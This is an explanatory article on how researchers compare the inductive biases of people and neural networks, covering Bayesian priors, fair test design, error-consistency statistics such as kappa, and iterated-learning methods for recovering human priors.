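# Comparing the inductive biases of people and neural networks

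## Inductive biases and what two theories of learning predict about them

An inductive bias is any factor other than the data that makes a learner favour some generalizations over others. Every learner needs one, because a finite set of examples always fits more than one rule. Psychologists study the inductive biases of children and adults to explain how people learn so much from so little data. Computer scientists study those of artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units whose connection strengths (weights) change during training. Comparing the two helps researchers decide when a network can serve as a model of human learning. It is also relevant to the question of how much a mind must already have before it can learn from experience.

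*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner is told that the string "1, 2 -> 3" is valid and has to say what other strings might be valid. One learner answers "3, 4 -> 5", reasoning along the number line. Another answers "3, 4 -> 3" because it is biased toward strings that share characters with the example. Someone who reads the arrow as a sum would answer "3, 4 -> 7". All three answers are consistent with the example. Whatever makes a learner settle on one of them is its inductive bias, which a researcher has to infer from the answer.

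### Bayes' rule

Probability theory gives a way to write this down. Let H be the set of hypotheses that a learner considers and d the data. The prior, p(h), is the probability that the learner gives to hypothesis h before seeing d. The likelihood, p(d | h), is the probability of seeing d if h were true. The posterior, p(h | d), is the probability that h deserves afterwards, and Bayes' rule fixes it:

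p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in H and makes the posteriors add up to one. The data affect the posterior only through the likelihood, so in a Bayesian model the prior represents the inductive bias. A hypothesis that the learner cannot consider has a prior of zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that results can be any whole number from 0 to 10, and that the learner expects a rule to give its own answer with probability 0.9 and each of the ten other numbers with probability 0.01. The learner starts with a prior of 0.6 on counting on, 0.3 on adding and 0.1 on "the result is always 3". After "1, 2 -> 3", all three likelihoods are 0.9, so they cancel and the posterior equals the prior. The learner's guess about the next string therefore depends entirely on its bias. After "3, 4 -> 7", prior times likelihood is 0.006 for counting on, 0.27 for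 adding and 0.001 for the constant 3, and dividing by the total gives adding a probability of about 97%. A learner who began with a prior of only 0.001 on adding would give adding a probability of about 8% after the same two examples and would need another like the second to reach 89%. Both learners come to favor adding, but the second needs more data. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, accordingly treat the amount of data that a learner needs as a clear signature of its biases.

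### Where a network's biases come from

A neural network has no list of hypotheses, but its weights do the same job. Each setting of the weights is one function from inputs to outputs, and training searches for a setting with low error. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic models of cognition*, put this in Bayesian terms: the error is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and the prior over weights is either uniform or favours small ones. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule gives

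−log p(w | d) = error(w) − log p(w) + constant

so training with a penalty on large weights amounts to looking for the most probable weights under a prior for small ones. That is correct and not very informative. A preference for small weights does not tell anyone whether a network will sort objects by shape or by texture. For that one has to look at the design choices.

Architecture, the pattern of connections, is the most commonly proposed source of a network's inductive biases. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every place in an image, so after learning a feature in one corner it can detect that feature anywhere. It has fewer free weights than a fully connected network and learns to classify images from less data. Transformers, which include large language models, take a sequence, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, and compute at each position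 how much attention to pay to every other position. They have no built-in representation of order, so designers add a code for position to each item.

The training objective matters too, because it determines which information is useful to keep. A network that learns to name photographs can discard whatever doesn't help with naming. In self-supervised training, the network is given no names and instead predicts one part of its input from another, such as a hidden patch of a picture from the rest of it. Language models learn this way by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, also matters. It usually works in many small steps that lower the error. A large network has many weight settings that fit its training data equally well, and the size and number of the steps affect which of these settings training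 reaches.

A network's starting weights also affect its inductive biases. These weights are normally random, but researchers can choose them by meta-learning. They train a network on many small tasks and look for starting weights that let it learn a new task of the same family in a few steps. Bencomo and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a network with such weights learned a new linguistic rule from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed roughly 20,000.

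They then trained 430 small networks of four types to test whether good starting weights could make up for differences in architecture. In one task, the networks learned concepts such as "red and striped" over 16 objects, presented either as pictures or as strings of bits. With five labelled examples and random starting weights, accuracy after 200 training steps ranged from 64% to 73%, depending on the architecture and the form of the input. With meta-learned starting weights, accuracy after a single step ranged from 82% to 86%, so much of the apparent effect of architecture had disappeared. In a second task, the networks had to infer a function from noisy samples, where the function gave the remainder after division by some fixed number. After practice with odd divisors, a recurrent network, which reads its input one piece at a time, had a mean squared error of 0.12 on odd divisors and 0.87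 on even ones. Meta-learning had given the network a bias that suited the tasks in the practice set but did not extend far beyond them.

Pretraining works in the same way, because the weights it produces are the starting point for later learning. What counts as "data" in the definition therefore depends on the task. Text that was data during pretraining is part of the bias when the network is later tested in an experiment, much as schooling is part of an adult participant's bias. A pretrained language model can also learn in two ways, each with its own biases. In-weight learning changes the weights, while in-context learning leaves them fixed and the model picks up the task from examples in its input. Griffiths and colleagues concluded in 2025 that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from networks trained from scratch, so a claim about the bias of neural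 networks needs to specify which networks it covers.

### The structured probabilistic and emergentist accounts

Two papers published together in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2010 set out the rival views of human learning that researchers use to interpret these comparisons.

The structured probabilistic account holds that people learn by probabilistic inference over structured representations such as rules, programs or causal graphs. Researchers using this approach identify the problem the mind has to solve, work out the ideal solution, and test which hypotheses and priors reproduce what people do. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate it with judgments about hidden properties. In one task, people learn that horses, cows and dolphins have some property and judge whether all mammals do. In another, people learn that an artifact is found near Houston, Durham and Orlando and judge whether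 it is found near all major American cities. A model that arranges the items in a tree fits the judgments about animals better, while a model that uses the same statistical rule but places the items in a two-dimensional space fits the judgments about cities better. The account describes what the mind computes, which many mechanisms could approximate, so it doesn't require people to calculate with Bayes' rule or the brain to store explicit trees.

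These authors object that connectionism, the practice of modelling cognition with neural networks, is committed in advance to representations without explicit structure and to very weak inductive biases. They think this leaves the speed of human learning unexplained. Preschoolers generalize a new word from a handful of examples, and they generalize it more narrowly when the examples are chosen from the things the word names than when they turn up by chance. A Bayesian learner does the same, because the likelihood of the examples depends on how they were selected.

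According to the emergentist account, structured behaviour arises from gradual learning in networks without built-in symbolic structure. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, regard hypotheses, grammars and even concepts as "sometimes helpful but often misleading" approximations to the underlying processes. They do not object to probability, and they accept that learners have biases, but only general ones that come from the architecture and the learning procedure and favour the discovery of structure in any domain. Their main example is a network that learns to complete statements such as "canary can ..." with "fly" and "sing". It separates plants from animals first and kinds of animal later, and it goes through a phase of calling a goat a dog if dogs were common in its training. It can also come to rely on shape in one domain and on colour in another,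 without a built-in rule about either.

McClelland and colleagues also object to the tree structure. Predatory birds, fish and mammals share properties across the branches of any taxonomy. A learner who must choose one structure will force such cases to fit, while a network's weights can settle on a blend. McClelland and colleagues make a similar point about infants of eight to ten months, who watch a toy go under a new lid and still reach for the old one. This error can occur even when no toy is hidden, and changing the infant's posture can eliminate it. These findings are hard to reconcile with the traditional explanation that such infants lack the hypothesis that objects exist independently of their actions.

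The two theories disagree most sharply about learning from instruction. Griffiths and colleagues argued that a child who hears that dolphins are really mammals can immediately move dolphins to another branch of a taxonomy and revise many inferences, whereas a connectionist model "cannot easily reconfigure itself through linguistic input". McClelland and colleagues replied that people can memorize such a fact in a moment but take years to deeply reorganize their concepts.

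### Predictions for three kinds of network

Neither paper discusses networks pretrained on human text, so we have to infer each side's predictions for those networks from its commitments. The predictions for the other two kinds follow more directly.

If the structured account is right, a network trained from scratch should have biases that are too weak. Given few examples, it should generalize unlike a person, and to match people it should need either far more data than they do or structure built in by a designer. If the emergentist account is right, human-like patterns should appear gradually with enough of the right experience, and the network should make human-like mistakes along the way. Failure to find these patterns would count against the emergentist account less than one might expect, because emergentists can attribute it to a thin training set or an unsuitable architecture. McClelland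 and colleagues themselves listed as an open question which architectures best promote the discovery of structure.

Training a network on what a child sees and hears removes much of that defence. The structured account implies that the network will still fall short of the child, who has better hypotheses about the same data. If a network with only generic biases matched the child in some domain, that would be strong evidence against the claim that people need structured constraints there. If it fell short, emergentists would have to explain what was missing. One candidate is a moving body, which their explanation of the infants' reaching error treats as part of the learning system. A network trained on recordings makes no movements of its own.

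Networks pretrained on human text are the hardest to interpret. They typically learn from trillions of tokens, while people learn from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, as Griffiths and colleagues report in the 2025 paper. The text also comes from people who already know grammar, logic and programming languages. An emergentist should expect such a network to behave in structured ways, with graded and context-dependent exceptions, and can count success as proof that structured behaviour does not require built-in symbols. A defender of the structured account can answer that the network learned the structure from its training text, and that networks and Bayesian models describe different levels of the same system, a position that Griffiths et al. (2024) later argued at length. The remark about linguistic input has held up less well, since language models can now perform new tasks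 from instructions and a few written examples. Still, a match between people and a pretrained model is weak evidence about how children learn, because no child has had that training.

### Structure and innateness

A learner can be structured without its structure being inborn. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that infants' early understanding of objects and other minds speeds up later learning, whether that understanding is innate or learned. A structured learner can also acquire much of its structure. One model that Griffiths and colleagues describe in the 2010 paper takes the observable features of a set of animals and infers that a tree accounts for them better than a ring, a set of clusters or a low-dimensional space.

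Researchers disagree about which biases people need to learn language. In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) begin with the observation that children learn the correct form of constructions for which they seem to have little or no direct evidence, which many linguists had taken as a sign of innate grammatical knowledge. In the Bayesian approach, the learner compares whole grammars by how well they account for a body of sentences, so researchers can measure how far a learner can get with minimal biases specific to language. The learner must still start with a range of possible grammars or structures and a prior over them. McClelland and colleagues object that this is considerable initial knowledge, though it is much less than being born with the grammar.

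Knowledge could also be innate without being symbolic. Evolution could have set a network's starting weights, much as meta-learning does, and Bencomo and colleagues present their work on starting weights partly as a way to study this possibility. The disputes over whether knowledge is innate and whether it is symbolic therefore need different evidence. An experiment that showed newborns keeping track of a hidden object would be evidence of something innate, but it would not show whether that was a rule about objects or a well-chosen set of weights.

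## Designing a fair test and scoring agreement

A person and a network may answer differently because they have different inductive biases, or because the test put one of them at a disadvantage. Psychologists have long faced this problem when comparing infants with adults or chimpanzees with people, and they deal with it by separating competence (what a learner knows) from performance (what it does in a particular situation). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argued that researchers who compared people with networks had neglected this distinction, and called for "species-fair" tests, in which neither learner fails because of a constraint unrelated to what it knows.

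### Failures that the task causes

One human failure of this kind involves adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with small pixel changes calculated to make a network give the wrong label. A network receives the exact pixel values, while people look at a screen through eyes that blur fine detail, and some of the changes are too small for a standard display to show. These differences could explain why people usually notice nothing, which some researchers took as evidence that people and networks process images very differently. Elsayed and colleagues, whose experiment Firestone describes, calculated changes that would still fool networks when the images first passed through a model of the human retina. The altered pictures of cats had visibly doglike features, and people who were shown them for a short time called them dogs.

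Networks also fail because of the task. Some label patterns of noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo" with high confidence, but they must choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "none of these". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, and people picked the network's label more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputed their statistics, although its reviewers noted that the re-analysis still found above-chance agreement.

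A fair test can also confirm a difference. Firestone cites an experiment in which nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find both tasks easy. Eyesight could not explain the gap, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so he counted it as a real limitation of those networks.

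### Choosing items, instructions and participants

People and networks should see the same items. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether people and networks misclassify the same distorted photographs. They could not use the human data from an earlier study because its participants had seen different images from one another, which allowed a comparison of average accuracy but not of individual errors. They therefore tested new participants on a shared set of images, cropped to the size that the networks receive.

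Even identical items can favour one learner if researchers used that learner to select them. Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until most people could no longer identify the object. Between the last recognizable crop and a slightly smaller one, people's accuracy fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for computer-vision algorithms. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the algorithms lack, but they had chosen the crops at the point where people fail. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) revisited the experiment with crops selected by a network, and the network's accuracy also dropped sharply. The usual sign of this problem is a gap that shrinks when the other learner is used to select the items.

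People and networks also need the same response options. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, choose among 1,000 categories, many of them breeds or species. If a person answers "dog" and the network names a breed of dog, directly comparing their labels would wrongly show a disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues gave people 16 broad categories and converted the networks' answers to those categories. They also asked each participant to name every category on the response screen before starting, which catches misunderstandings that would otherwise look like visual errors.

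Instructions are harder to match when only one learner understands speech. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught invented categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network. Each child saw six pairs of pictures per category, for six seconds a pair. On unlabelled pairs the children heard only "Look at these!", but the network received a signal showing whether the two pictures belonged to the same category. The network also made 200 passes through its training data. These differences favour the network, so its failures in this study are more informative than its successes.

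Viewing time affects the result because people can look again and reconsider. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask, to make human visual processing as similar as possible to that of a network that processes its input in a single pass. They acknowledge that people might do better with more time, so any advantage a network shows in this experiment is an advantage at recognizing images seen briefly.

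Participants need practice because someone who has not yet learned where the buttons are will make mistakes that have nothing to do with the pictures. These mistakes should become less frequent over the first blocks of trials. Participants in the 2021 experiments therefore completed 320 practice trials with feedback on undistorted images. They received no trial-by-trial feedback during the test itself because it would have taught them about the distortions. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) also recommends shuffling the order of the items for each participant. Otherwise two tired people may miss the same late items and appear to agree about which pictures are hard.

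A test also needs enough participants and enough trained networks, or a difference between two learners may disappear when someone repeats the experiment. The random seed of a training run determines the network's starting weights and usually the order of its examples, so one run is comparable to one participant. Qiu and Leong trained their network with 20 seeds and used a pilot study to estimate that 21 children would give at least a 90% chance of detecting each main effect. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls the habit of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability "anthropofabulation", and testing real people helps guard against it.

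Finally, the items should be absent from the network's training data, which has become difficult to arrange. ImageNet-C, a standard set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar faults, tested generalization in networks trained on clean photographs. Many newer networks train on LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures with the same faults there. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect familiarity with these faults. Their paper, *LAION-C*, introduces six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Networks that had scored about equally well on ImageNet-C differed widely on the new images.

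Li and colleagues also measured how much familiarity with the distortions improves accuracy. When they trained one network on the new distortions, its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on the mosaics and from 25% to 67% on photographs partly covered with other images. Griffiths and colleagues call for the same precaution with language models, using tasks sufficiently different from anything in the training text.

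### From accuracy to error consistency

Accuracy is the simplest score, but two learners can both get 80% of items right and fail on different ones. Comparing which kinds of item each learner finds harder reveals more. In the hardest version of Qiu and Leong's task, with all six pairs labelled, children scored 90% on categories defined by shape, 82% on pattern and 48% on size. The networks scored 60%, 93% and 100%, the reverse order. The overall averages, 73% for children and 84% for networks, don't show this reversal. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the children's score counted only the category members they identified, while the networks' score also counted the non-members they rejected.

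For a finer comparison, researchers can correlate the share of people who get each image right with a measure such as the network's confidence in the correct answer. Even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1, because a limited number of participants gives a noisy estimate of how hard each image is. The highest correlation it could be expected to reach is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers split the participants into two random halves, correlate the halves' results and correct for each half being smaller than the full group, which gives the reliability of the human data. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a network that correlates at 0.6 with people explains 0.36/0.64, or about 56%, of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

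*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) applies similar reasoning to judgments of city scenes. Models that take both images and text generally agreed more with people on questions where people agreed more with one another. A model's disagreement with people is most informative where people agree with one another, because the image then probably contains evidence that the model didn't use or its instructions didn't cover.

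Error consistency compares two individual observers, without averaging over people first. It measures how often they are right and wrong on the same items, corrected for chance, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both observers get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two observers who are each 90% correct should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items by chance. If they agree on 88%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. On 100 images, each observer would make ten errors and they would share four of them, compared with one expected by chance.

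A kappa of 1 means that the observers err on exactly the same items, 0 means that their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for equally accurate observers as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed agreement. Kappa ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it an elephant, they count as agreeing.

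Kappa is also hard to interpret when the accuracies differ. Suppose one observer is 90% correct and the other 60%. Even if the second observer misses every item that the first one misses, they agree on only 70% of items, against 58% expected by chance, so kappa cannot exceed 0.29. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues recommend items that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy. They also found that, in simulations with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for kappa was about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines that researchers were trying to measure.

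### People and networks on distorted images

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to this field in 2020. They used existing data from ten people who had classified line drawings, silhouettes and images combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. On 1,280 of these combined images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. CORnet-S, designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better at 0.066, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, reached 0.080. The kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on the combined images or the line drawings.

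The 2020 paper concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, on the grounds that similar errors are necessary, though not sufficient, for a shared strategy. The distinction between performance and competence weakens that inference, because differences in eyesight or attention can also produce different errors. Firestone points out that a small child would probably score badly on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their similarity to primate brains and behaviour, despite having a human brain.

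The 2021 study was much larger, with 90 participants, 85,120 trials, 52 networks and 17 sets of distorted images. The best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, but their errors still differed from people's. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text, came closest to people. Training data seemed to matter more than architecture. On sketches, two networks with different architectures, both trained on ImageNet, had a kappa of 0.74, while two with the same architecture but different training images had a kappa of 0.44.

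The results also varied with the type of distortion. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other twelve. This pattern may be partly arithmetic, because the highest possible kappa rises as a network's accuracy gets closer to that of people. On the five sets, people were more accurate than the networks, so better networks came closer to human accuracy, while on the other twelve the networks had already overtaken people. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes at least some of the low agreement in the 2020 results to differences in accuracy. It compared networks with recordings from monkeys' brains and found an average kappa of 0.13, against 0.22 between the monkeys themselves. That gap is much smaller than the one between people and networks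 in 2020.

Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the 2021 results and for Brain-Score. They still found a general gap between people and networks, but many of the reported differences between individual networks were not statistically significant. A ranking of networks by how human their errors are therefore deserves little trust unless it includes confidence intervals.

*LAION-C* appears to report the most recent kappa values for large vision networks. Li and colleagues collected 11,400 responses from 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to view each image, and tested 58 vision networks. The best network was far more accurate than the best person on three of the six distortions and about equal on the others, although people still beat every network on the strongest version of one distortion. Kappa between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older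 networks in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that vision networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and suspect that some use cues such as background pixels. But where networks are far more accurate than people, kappa would be low even if the two shared as many errors as possible.

Newer vision-language models have narrowed the accuracy gap with people on a different task, describing scenes in writing. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares descriptions by people and by models from the past ten years. On the harder of two image sets, the older models did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while a recent Gemini model did about as well as people. Gemini still made some odd errors, such as mistaking a wall lamp for another gun. The study sorts errors by type but does not calculate kappa, so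 it does not show whether these models and people fail on the same images.

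## Recovering human priors from chains of people

Error consistency does not reveal a learner's prior. A single experiment often cannot reveal it either, because the prior may have little effect on any one answer. Iterated learning makes that effect visible by repeating the inference. Each person in a chain learns from what the previous person produced, so the prior affects every step, while the data that started the chain enter only once.

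The linguist Simon Kirby introduced iterated learning as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) showed that if learners follow Bayes' rule and sample hypotheses from their posterior distributions, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

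### Why a chain converges to the prior

The first learner sees some data and calculates the posterior probability of each hypothesis. The learner then picks one hypothesis at random, with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and uses it to produce new data. The second learner sees only the new data and does the same, and so on along the chain. Griffiths and Kalish assume that the learners share one prior and know how probable each hypothesis makes each set of data.

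Each learner's hypothesis then depends only on the previous learner's, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. The probability of moving from hypothesis j to hypothesis i is

q(i | j) = Σ p(i | d) p(d | j)

where the sum runs over all possible data d. A distribution over hypotheses is stationary if another step leaves it unchanged. To check that the prior is stationary, suppose that one learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. This learner's data then have probability p(d), the average of p(d | h) over the prior, and the next learner holds hypothesis i with probability

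Σ p(i | d) p(d) = Σ p(d | i) p(i) = p(i)

The first equality is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by p(d). The second holds because the probabilities of all possible data under hypothesis i add up to one. If the chain can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other, and does not cycle through them in a fixed order, it has only one stationary distribution and approaches it from any starting point.

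Statisticians know this procedure as Gibbs sampling. When two variables are hard to draw together, a Gibbs sampler draws each in turn, given the current value of the other. For the joint distribution p(d, h) = p(d | h) p(h), that means drawing a hypothesis given the data and then data given the hypothesis, as successive learners do. Results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply to chains of learners, including the result that the distance from the stationary distribution shrinks geometrically with the number of steps.

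In a small example, hypothesis A has a prior of 0.8 and hypothesis B a prior of 0.2. Each learner passes on a single datum, either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B. A learner who sees a 1 gives A a posterior of 0.56/0.62, or 0.903. A learner who sees a 0 gives A a posterior of 0.24/0.38, or 0.632. If the previous learner held A, the next one holds A with probability 0.7 × 0.903 + 0.3 × 0.632 = 0.822. If the previous learner held B, that probability is 0.3 × 0.903 + 0.7 × 0.632 = 0.713.

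In the long run, the share x of learners who hold A must satisfy x = 0.822x + 0.713(1 − x), which gives x = 0.8, the prior. The chain converges quickly. When the first learner holds B, the next three hold A with probabilities of 0.713, 0.791 and 0.799. An experimenter who didn't know the prior could estimate it by running many such chains and counting the share that end at A.

### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

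The result depends on learners sampling their hypotheses from the posterior. Suppose they always pick the most probable hypothesis instead. In the example, A's posterior probability is above one half after either datum, so every learner would pick A. The experimenter would conclude that people cannot consider B at all, although they give it a prior of 0.2.

Maximizing can also hide a prior. With a prior of 0.6 on A, a learner picks A after a 1 and B after a 0, so the chain moves between the hypotheses equally often in each direction and settles at 0.5. Applying the formulas of Griffiths and Kalish to several priors gives the following shares of learners who hold A in the long run:

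| Prior on A | Learners who sample | Learners who maximize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The distortion can be large when there are many hypotheses. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths simulated languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes. A language is completely regular if all its meanings belong to the same class. The learners had only a slight bias towards regularity, and the four completely regular languages together had a prior probability of about 2%. When learners always chose the language with the highest posterior probability, those four languages made up 58% of the long-run distribution if each learner saw ten examples, and 84% if each saw three.

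Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in the journal version of that paper, concluded that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong linguistic universals. Kirby (2017), reviewing the same simulations in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, noted that the learners needed some bias towards regularity but that its strength made no difference to the outcome. This undermines one argument for strong innate constraints on language. It also makes a prior harder to measure, because the endpoint of a chain of maximizers shows which hypotheses people favour but gives little indication of how strongly.

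Experiments can test whether people sample or maximize. Griffiths and Kalish cite many in which people match probabilities, choosing an option about as often as it is likely to be right, as sampling predicts. Their analysis also suggests running some chains with three examples per person and others with ten, to see whether they end in the same place. The endpoint of a chain of samplers does not depend on how much data each learner receives, while the endpoint of a chain of maximizers usually does.

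### Functions, proportions and everyday quantities

The first test of the theory with people used functions, because earlier experiments had shown that people most easily learn straight lines with a positive slope. On each training trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and adjusted the height of a vertical bar to match it according to an unknown rule. A third bar then showed the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student answered 50 more without feedback, and those answers became the training items for the next student. The 288 students formed 32 chains of nine, and none knew that their answers would train anyone.

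Eight chains started from a rising line, eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairs of widths and heights. By the end, 28 of the 32 had converged to a rising line, most within a few generations. Three ended on a falling line and one had not settled. This is good evidence for the method, because chains with very different starting points reached the bias that earlier experiments had found, but it is weaker evidence about the exact prior. Two of the three chains that ended on a falling line had started there, so they may not have run long enough. Also, 28 out of 32 would estimate the prior probability of a rising line only if the students sampled from their posterior distributions.

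The method is more useful where a single judgment barely depends on the prior. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran these procedures on a language model in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They also describe chains in which people estimated proportions. In some, a person saw the results of coin flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. In others, a person saw how often each of two words named an object. The estimates drifted towards 0 and 1, which implies a U-shaped prior, meaning that people expect a coin to favour one side heavily and an object to have one usual name. Linguists use the term "regularization" for the tendency to replace mixed usage with consistent usage.

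A single estimate from one person could easily fail to distinguish a strongly U-shaped prior from a flat one. Suppose a person hears one word in 7 of 10 cases. The posterior mean is 8/12, or 0.67, with a flat prior and 7.1/10.2, or 0.70, with a strongly U-shaped prior (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.1). Ordinary variation between participants could easily hide this difference of 0.03. But at the end of a long chain of people who each sample from their posterior, the estimated proportion would be below 0.1 or above 0.9 about 81% of the time under the U-shaped prior and only 20% of the time under the flat one.

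In chains about everyday quantities, the experimenter generates each new question from the previous prediction. For example, a participant learns that a cake has been in the oven for 20 minutes and predicts its total baking time. If the prediction is 45 minutes, the next question uses a time drawn at random between 0 and 45 minutes. People may find it hard to write down a whole distribution of baking times, but they can make single predictions, and a long enough chain of these recovers the distribution. Other chains covered men's lifespans, the box-office takings and running times of films, the lengths of poems and the reigns of pharaohs.

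Researchers have also used iterated learning to estimate priors over categories and over the strengths of causes, changing only the kind of hypothesis. For example, an experimenter can show one person some members of a category, ask which other objects belong to it, and show the next person a random sample of the objects the first person chose. Griffiths and Kalish warn against treating the recovered prior as innate, since it also reflects memory limits and experience in other domains.

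### Serial reproduction

In serial reproduction, a person sees something, reproduces it from memory, and passes the reproduction to the next person. Remembering is an inference, even though no one has to infer a rule, because a memory is a noisy record of what the person saw. The noise determines the likelihood, which is the probability of each memory given the original, and the person's expectations are the prior.

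Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, give a version in which both the prior and the noise are Gaussian (bell-shaped). If the prior has mean μ and variance δ², and the noise has variance σ², then the next reproduction is on average

(1 − λ) × current value + λ × μ, where λ = σ² / (σ² + δ²)

People rely more on their prior when their memory is noisier. Suppose they expect a line to be about 100 pixels long, with a standard deviation of 20, and memory adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. Then λ, the weight on the prior, is 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2, so each person's reproduction is on average a fifth closer to 100 pixels than the line they saw. A chain that starts at 140 pixels is on average at 132 after one person and at about 104 after ten.

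The spread of the reproductions depends on how people choose their answers. If people sample from their posteriors, the lengths at the end of many chains have a standard deviation of 20, the same as the prior, but in the same model this falls to about 13 if each person gives a single best guess. The average matches the prior's in both cases, but best guesses make people's expectations look narrower than they are.

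Thompson and Griffiths applied serial reproduction to virtual arrowheads whose width and length each ranged from 50 to 150 pixels. In 25 chains of ten people, each person briefly saw an arrowhead and then reconstructed it. The average reconstruction was 103.2 pixels wide and 107.5 long, slightly but significantly larger than the middle of the range. Another 1,000 people, also in chains, then tried to design the best arrowhead for a virtual hunt. Each person reconstructed the previous design from memory and had four practice hunts to improve it. People scored 950 points on average when the best design was close to the average from the first experiment, compared with 856 when it was farthest away. The bias estimated in the first experiment therefore predicted how well other people did on a different task, which supports the estimate more strongly than agreement between repeated chains would.

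In an experiment described in Kirby's review, Tamariz and Kirby had chains of people copy abstract drawings. In some chains the drawing stayed in view, and in others people could no longer see it once they started to draw. Both kinds of chain accumulated errors, but the drawings became simpler only when people drew from memory, as measured by how far software could compress the scanned images. Random copying errors alone would not explain that difference.

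Experimenters have used similar chains for remembered locations, where a person sees a dot and then marks where it was from memory, and for rhythms, where a listener taps back a short pattern and the taps become the next pattern. These tasks suit the method because people can reproduce the whole stimulus in one go, which few could do with a face.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo with People and Gibbs Sampling with People

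Two other methods do not require people to reproduce anything. They estimate what people associate with a word or a quality, such as which colours count as lavender or what a serious face looks like. The prior they recover is what a person expects a member of a category to be like before seeing one.

In Markov chain Monte Carlo with People, a participant sees two stimuli and chooses the one that better fits the category. One is the current state of the chain and the other is a random variation on it. The chosen stimulus becomes the current state, and the experimenter generates a new variation. If π(s) is the probability of stimulus s under the participant's idea of the category, the method requires that

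p(choose new) = π(new) / (π(new) + π(current))

Under this rule, a person should choose a colour 75% of the time if it is three times as probable as the alternative. A chain that follows the rule has π as its stationary distribution, provided that each change is as likely to be proposed as its reverse.

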